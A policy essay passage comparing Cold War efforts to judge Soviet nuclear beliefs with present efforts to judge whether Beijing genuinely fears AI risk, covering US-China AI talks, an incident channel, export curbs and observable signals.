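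On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024,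 when he and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

Xi also had reasons to be agreeable that were unrelated to AI risk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls". A promise to cooperate on AI safety could have helped do that while requiring little of China.

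The promised second round of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the round for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. He proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, no report had surfaced that the round had taken place. The two sides may have met without publicity, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that Beijing or Washington had lost interest.

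The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence of what Beijing believes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Beijing could agree to the channel only for the diplomatic credit and never build the reporting system. If it made its companies report their failures and told Washington about the worst ones, it would be accepting burdens that none of its speeches has required.

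## Which lessons carry over to Beijing, and which do not

People who write about AI often draw on nuclear history, but mostly to design policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: early control of a new technology, international strategy, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these areas covers working out what a rival government believes. Other writers use the Soviet Union as a guide to bargaining with China. China Books Review's *Before parity* casts China in the Soviet role and concludes that credible talks on controlling AI must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between judging Soviet beliefs about nuclear war and judging Chinese beliefs about AI, so the one here is a first attempt.

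### Five lessons and five Chinese examples

Soviet manuals were weak evidence of what the Politburo expected from a nuclear war, because officers had to write about fighting and winning whatever their leaders thought. Chinese technical standards raise a similar problem, because people drafting a risk framework have to list risks. The version TC260 issued in September 2025, a year before Framework 3.0, added a scheme for grading risks and a new risk, the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described that version as showing how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks of AI, but the document does not show whether China's leaders share that understanding.

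The lesson therefore carries over, but while the manuals made Soviet leaders look more confident than they were, a risk framework may exaggerate how worried Chinese leaders are. Standards become better evidence once the government makes companies obey them, because it is then giving something up.

Former officials said that arms factories drove part of the Soviet build-up and delivered missiles the armed forces had no use for. In China, competing companies build most of the AI. The Cipher Brief, an American publication on national security, reports that MiniMax earns roughly 70 percent of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to win customers for its cloud business, and DeepSeek gave away its models to attract researchers. Treating each release as a step in a government plan would repeat a mistake Americans made about Soviet missiles.

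This lesson applies even more strongly to China, where companies have commercial reasons to build AI. Soviet factories had no real customer but the state. But commerce does not explain the Chinese government's own spending. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, find that China is investing in several routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

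An analyst can also misread a slow pace as a sign of what leaders want. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind American ones, and that Zhipu AI had allegedly postponed releases because it lacked advanced chips. Soviet missiles were likewise less accurate than Americans feared because engineers had fallen short, whatever the leaders wanted.

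Brezhnev trembled at a simulated American strike but kept paying for new missiles, so a leader can fear a catastrophe and still prepare for it. An export proposal that two Chinese ministries published on 16 October 2026 may reflect similarly mixed motives. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that companies would need a licence to send the most powerful models abroad. The proposal would ban exports of any AI highly capable of writing and running malicious code, escaping from a test environment or copying itself. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aims included ensuring "that AI remains under human control".

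*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, offers a more commercial explanation, grouping the licences for powerful models with rules that mainly protect intellectual property. The proposal also covers only exports. A system that can copy itself is at least as dangerous inside China as abroad, so a government that mainly feared losing control would have started with limits at home.

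The lesson about fear carries over only as a warning. Racing to build AI does not prove that Chinese leaders are unafraid of it, nor is it evidence that they are afraid. The parallel is also loose, because a Soviet shelter might have saved lives in a war that someone else started, whereas a more capable AI system adds to the danger.

Team B's sponsors chose members known for their sombre views, and the panel reached a sombre conclusion. Researchers can bias their findings in the same way by selecting quotations. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found that experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control. But they had looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats, and said they were not trying to describe the debate over how likely such risks were. They would have found concern whether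 it was common or rare. MIRI likewise gathered Chinese statements "demonstrating their desire to coordinate", and could not have learned from them how widespread that desire was.

A better method is to choose the documents before searching them for signs of worry about AI. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed 44 American and Chinese documents, leaving out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own public. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. However, the areas of strong agreement they highlight include transparency and reliability, which are very different concerns from human extinction.

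Hawks also have a selection problem. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology executives promoting a story that served their companies. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". This lesson carries over completely because it concerns the people judging a government rather than the government itself.

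Team B treated Soviet treaties as a trick and Soviet caution as weakness, so almost nothing could have changed its mind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, come close to treating China the same way. They published through the National Institute for Public Policy, which reprinted parts of Team B's report in 2025. They write that "adversaries' intentions are clear" and that China will join an agreement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage. On their account, Beijing is racing if it refuses to sign and "intends to cheat" if it signs, and even if it seems to comply, nobody can check. They would say the same whether or not Chinese leaders were worried, so a reader cannot learn from their argument whether those leaders are.

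Their policy advice could still be right. They cite the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms treaties, and a government can cheat whether it is frightened or confident.

Doves can make the same mistake by overusing the lesson about fear. If Beijing regulates AI, they can say it is afraid, and if it races, they can say it is afraid but unable to stop alone. Anyone who argues this way should explain what Beijing would do differently if it were not worried.

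### Assuming that Beijing thinks like Washington

Americans blamed mirror-imaging for hiding both Soviet ambition and Soviet fear, and it can mislead hawks and doves about China too.

Doves may be wrong to assume that a Chinese official who talks about losing control means the same thing as a worried researcher in California. The dominant theory in leading American laboratories is that AI will reach human level and beyond by improving itself. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that Chinese laboratories understand the term AGI differently, partly because they are short of computing power. Officials who hear mostly about factories, robots and online speech may fear unemployment or disorder far more than a machine that resists shutdown.

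Hawks are mirror-imaging when they assume that Beijing wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) as American companies do. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the story of an escalating race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". The question is unsettled, and ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents it as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. Counting how often Chinese speakers mention AGI would not settle it, because some Chinese laboratories may already be doing work that Silicon Valley would consider a step towards AGI, without calling it that.

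### Where the comparison breaks down

By the 1970s nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and governments had tested hundreds more. Soviet scientists could tell their leaders roughly how many people an attack would kill, so a leader who listened had a definite estimate to believe. Nobody has measured what would happen if people lost control of an AI system much more capable than they are, and experts disagree about whether such a loss of control is likely. The Wire China reported in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was close. It was also unclear whether the country's top leaders wanted it.

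China's leaders may therefore have no settled belief about AI for analysts to discover. Politburo members who spoke frankly might give different answers, or repeat what they heard in their last briefing. Even in the nuclear case, which was better measured, the Soviet arms adviser Vitalii Kataev could not say how his leaders would have responded to a small American strike. If so, analysts would do better to ask whom Chinese leaders would consult in an emergency and what those people think. The views of scientists with access to the leadership would then matter more than if the leaders had already made up their minds.

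Analysts can also see far more of the technology than their predecessors could. American intelligence took until 1985 to correct its estimate of one Soviet missile's accuracy. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so an outsider can download a new model and test it the same day. The companies usually keep the training data and code private, and the October proposal might reduce what they publish. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to observe a rival's progress towards superhuman AI. Even perfect knowledge of Chinese models would mostly reveal what the models can do, and the dispute over Soviet missiles showed that capabilities are weak evidence of what leaders believe.

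Losing control of AI also differs from war because there is no enemy government to deter. Soviet leaders could hope to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, but such threats would not work against an AI system that had escaped its developers. That system could harm China whether it came from Beijing or San Francisco, so Chinese leaders might fear their own laboratories without fearing Washington. Much of the Soviet dispute concerned victory, superiority and preemption, which have no close counterpart in loss of control, though they may in military uses of AI. The central question about Beijing is whether it would stop a dangerous project of its own when stopping required a large sacrifice.

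Chinese policy on AI can also change faster than Soviet missile programmes did, so statements from 2024 are already old evidence. The Soviet leadership chose its new missiles near Yalta in 1969, and improved versions were still arriving a decade later. In 2023, as Wasil and Durgin record, the Chinese government called for making AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". Three years later its ministries proposed export licences for the most powerful models. The change may prove small, since the ministries also promised automatic licences for some open-source exports, and Colville thinks it is unclear whether the rules will add more than paperwork. But a serious accident could change the leaders' minds within weeks.

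### The cost of being wrong

An analyst can err by believing leaders who falsely claim to be worried, or by dismissing leaders who really are. Suppose Brezhnev was lying when he called it madness to expect to win a nuclear war, and Washington had believed him. It might have ratified SALT II, cancelled the MX and let Moscow keep its lead in land-based missiles. Soviet leaders might then have pushed harder in a crisis. But the United States could have withstood the mistake, because its submarines and bombers would still have made an attack ruinous for Moscow, whether or not Brezhnev was honest.

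Washington came closer to making the opposite mistake. It bought more missiles able to destroy Soviet silos and command posts, partly because many officials thought Moscow was confident of winning. Those missiles frightened Soviet leaders, who already dreaded an attack and whose officers had plans to strike first if one seemed imminent. Soviet behaviour gave Washington several other reasons to rearm. Still, the worst possible result of misreading Moscow was a nuclear war that neither side wanted, a far greater harm than a few lost concessions.

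The balance of risks may differ with AI. If American companies slowed down because of Chinese promises and Chinese companies did not, a nine-month American lead could disappear in less than a year. Nothing would protect the United States as its submarines did in the Cold War. But if Beijing was really worried and Washington dismissed its concerns, the two countries might miss an agreement they both wanted.

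How sure an analyst needs to be that Beijing is sincere depends on how much harm misplaced trust would do compared with misplaced suspicion. If misplaced trust would do three times as much harm, trusting Beijing makes sense only when the chance that it is sincere exceeds 75 percent. If inspections or other checks made the two mistakes equally harmful, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. Dodge and Hochberg think that effective checks are almost impossible, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. If they are right, the United States would need strong evidence of Beijing's sincerity before accepting large limits on its own companies.

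A smaller step, such as an emergency channel, would be useful even with an insincere partner. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could assure the other that AI agents' intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack, and hawks have as much reason as doves to want an answer.

### Evidence to watch for

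Some events would tell an analyst much more about Beijing than another speech would, and the table names them in advance.

| Observation | How it should move an analyst | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators require tests for loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and hold back a leading Chinese model that fails | Strongly towards concern | The delay would hurt a company that Beijing wants to succeed |
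| China makes its developers report serious incidents and tells Washington about an embarrassing one | Strongly towards concern | Silence would be easier and would protect its reputation |
| The ministries restrict the building of self-copying AI at home as well as its export | Moderately towards concern | Protecting trade secrets would not explain it |
| Regulators learn that a Chinese system has escaped its controls and let the work continue unchanged | Strongly away from concern | They could no longer regard the danger as hypothetical |
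| Chinese companies obtain plenty of advanced chips and build much larger models without new safeguards | Moderately away from concern | Competition would still push them, but so costly a fear should show somewhere |
| Beijing rejects checkable limits that would bind both countries and preserve its relative position | Moderately away from concern | Fear of falling behind would not explain the refusal, though dislike of inspectors might |

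A commentator in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* makes a similar case for the first of these. He thinks American leaders will not take Chinese speeches about safety seriously while China's leading developers lack Western-style safety policies, and that requiring them would give Beijing's appeals more weight. But companies could easily adopt written policies without following them, so an analyst should wait to see whether one ever delays a release.

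The details of the incident channel matter for the same reason. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks how the two governments will define an incident and "who sits at each end". If the person answering in Beijing is a diplomat who cannot demand information from a laboratory, the channel may calm a crisis, but outsiders will learn little from it about how seriously China treats failures at home.

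The terms of any American offer also affect what a refusal means. In 1946 Washington proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Moscow rejected it, and Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet leadership saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The rejection was poor evidence about whether Stalin feared the bomb, and a Chinese refusal to freeze the present American lead in AI would be equally poor evidence about whether Xi fears AI.

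Other events should barely change anyone's view of Beijing. On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin jointly reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Signing a similar statement about AI would be weak evidence, because it would be easy to sign and awkward to refuse. A missed meeting would also be weak evidence. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after May 2024, and either could have been responsible.

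Analysts on both sides should also make predictions with dates. Someone who thinks Beijing is worried might predict that it will delay at least one important Chinese model by the end of 2028 for safety reasons other than political content, and should become less confident if it doesn't. Someone who thinks Beijing is only racing should say now whether such a delay would change their mind.
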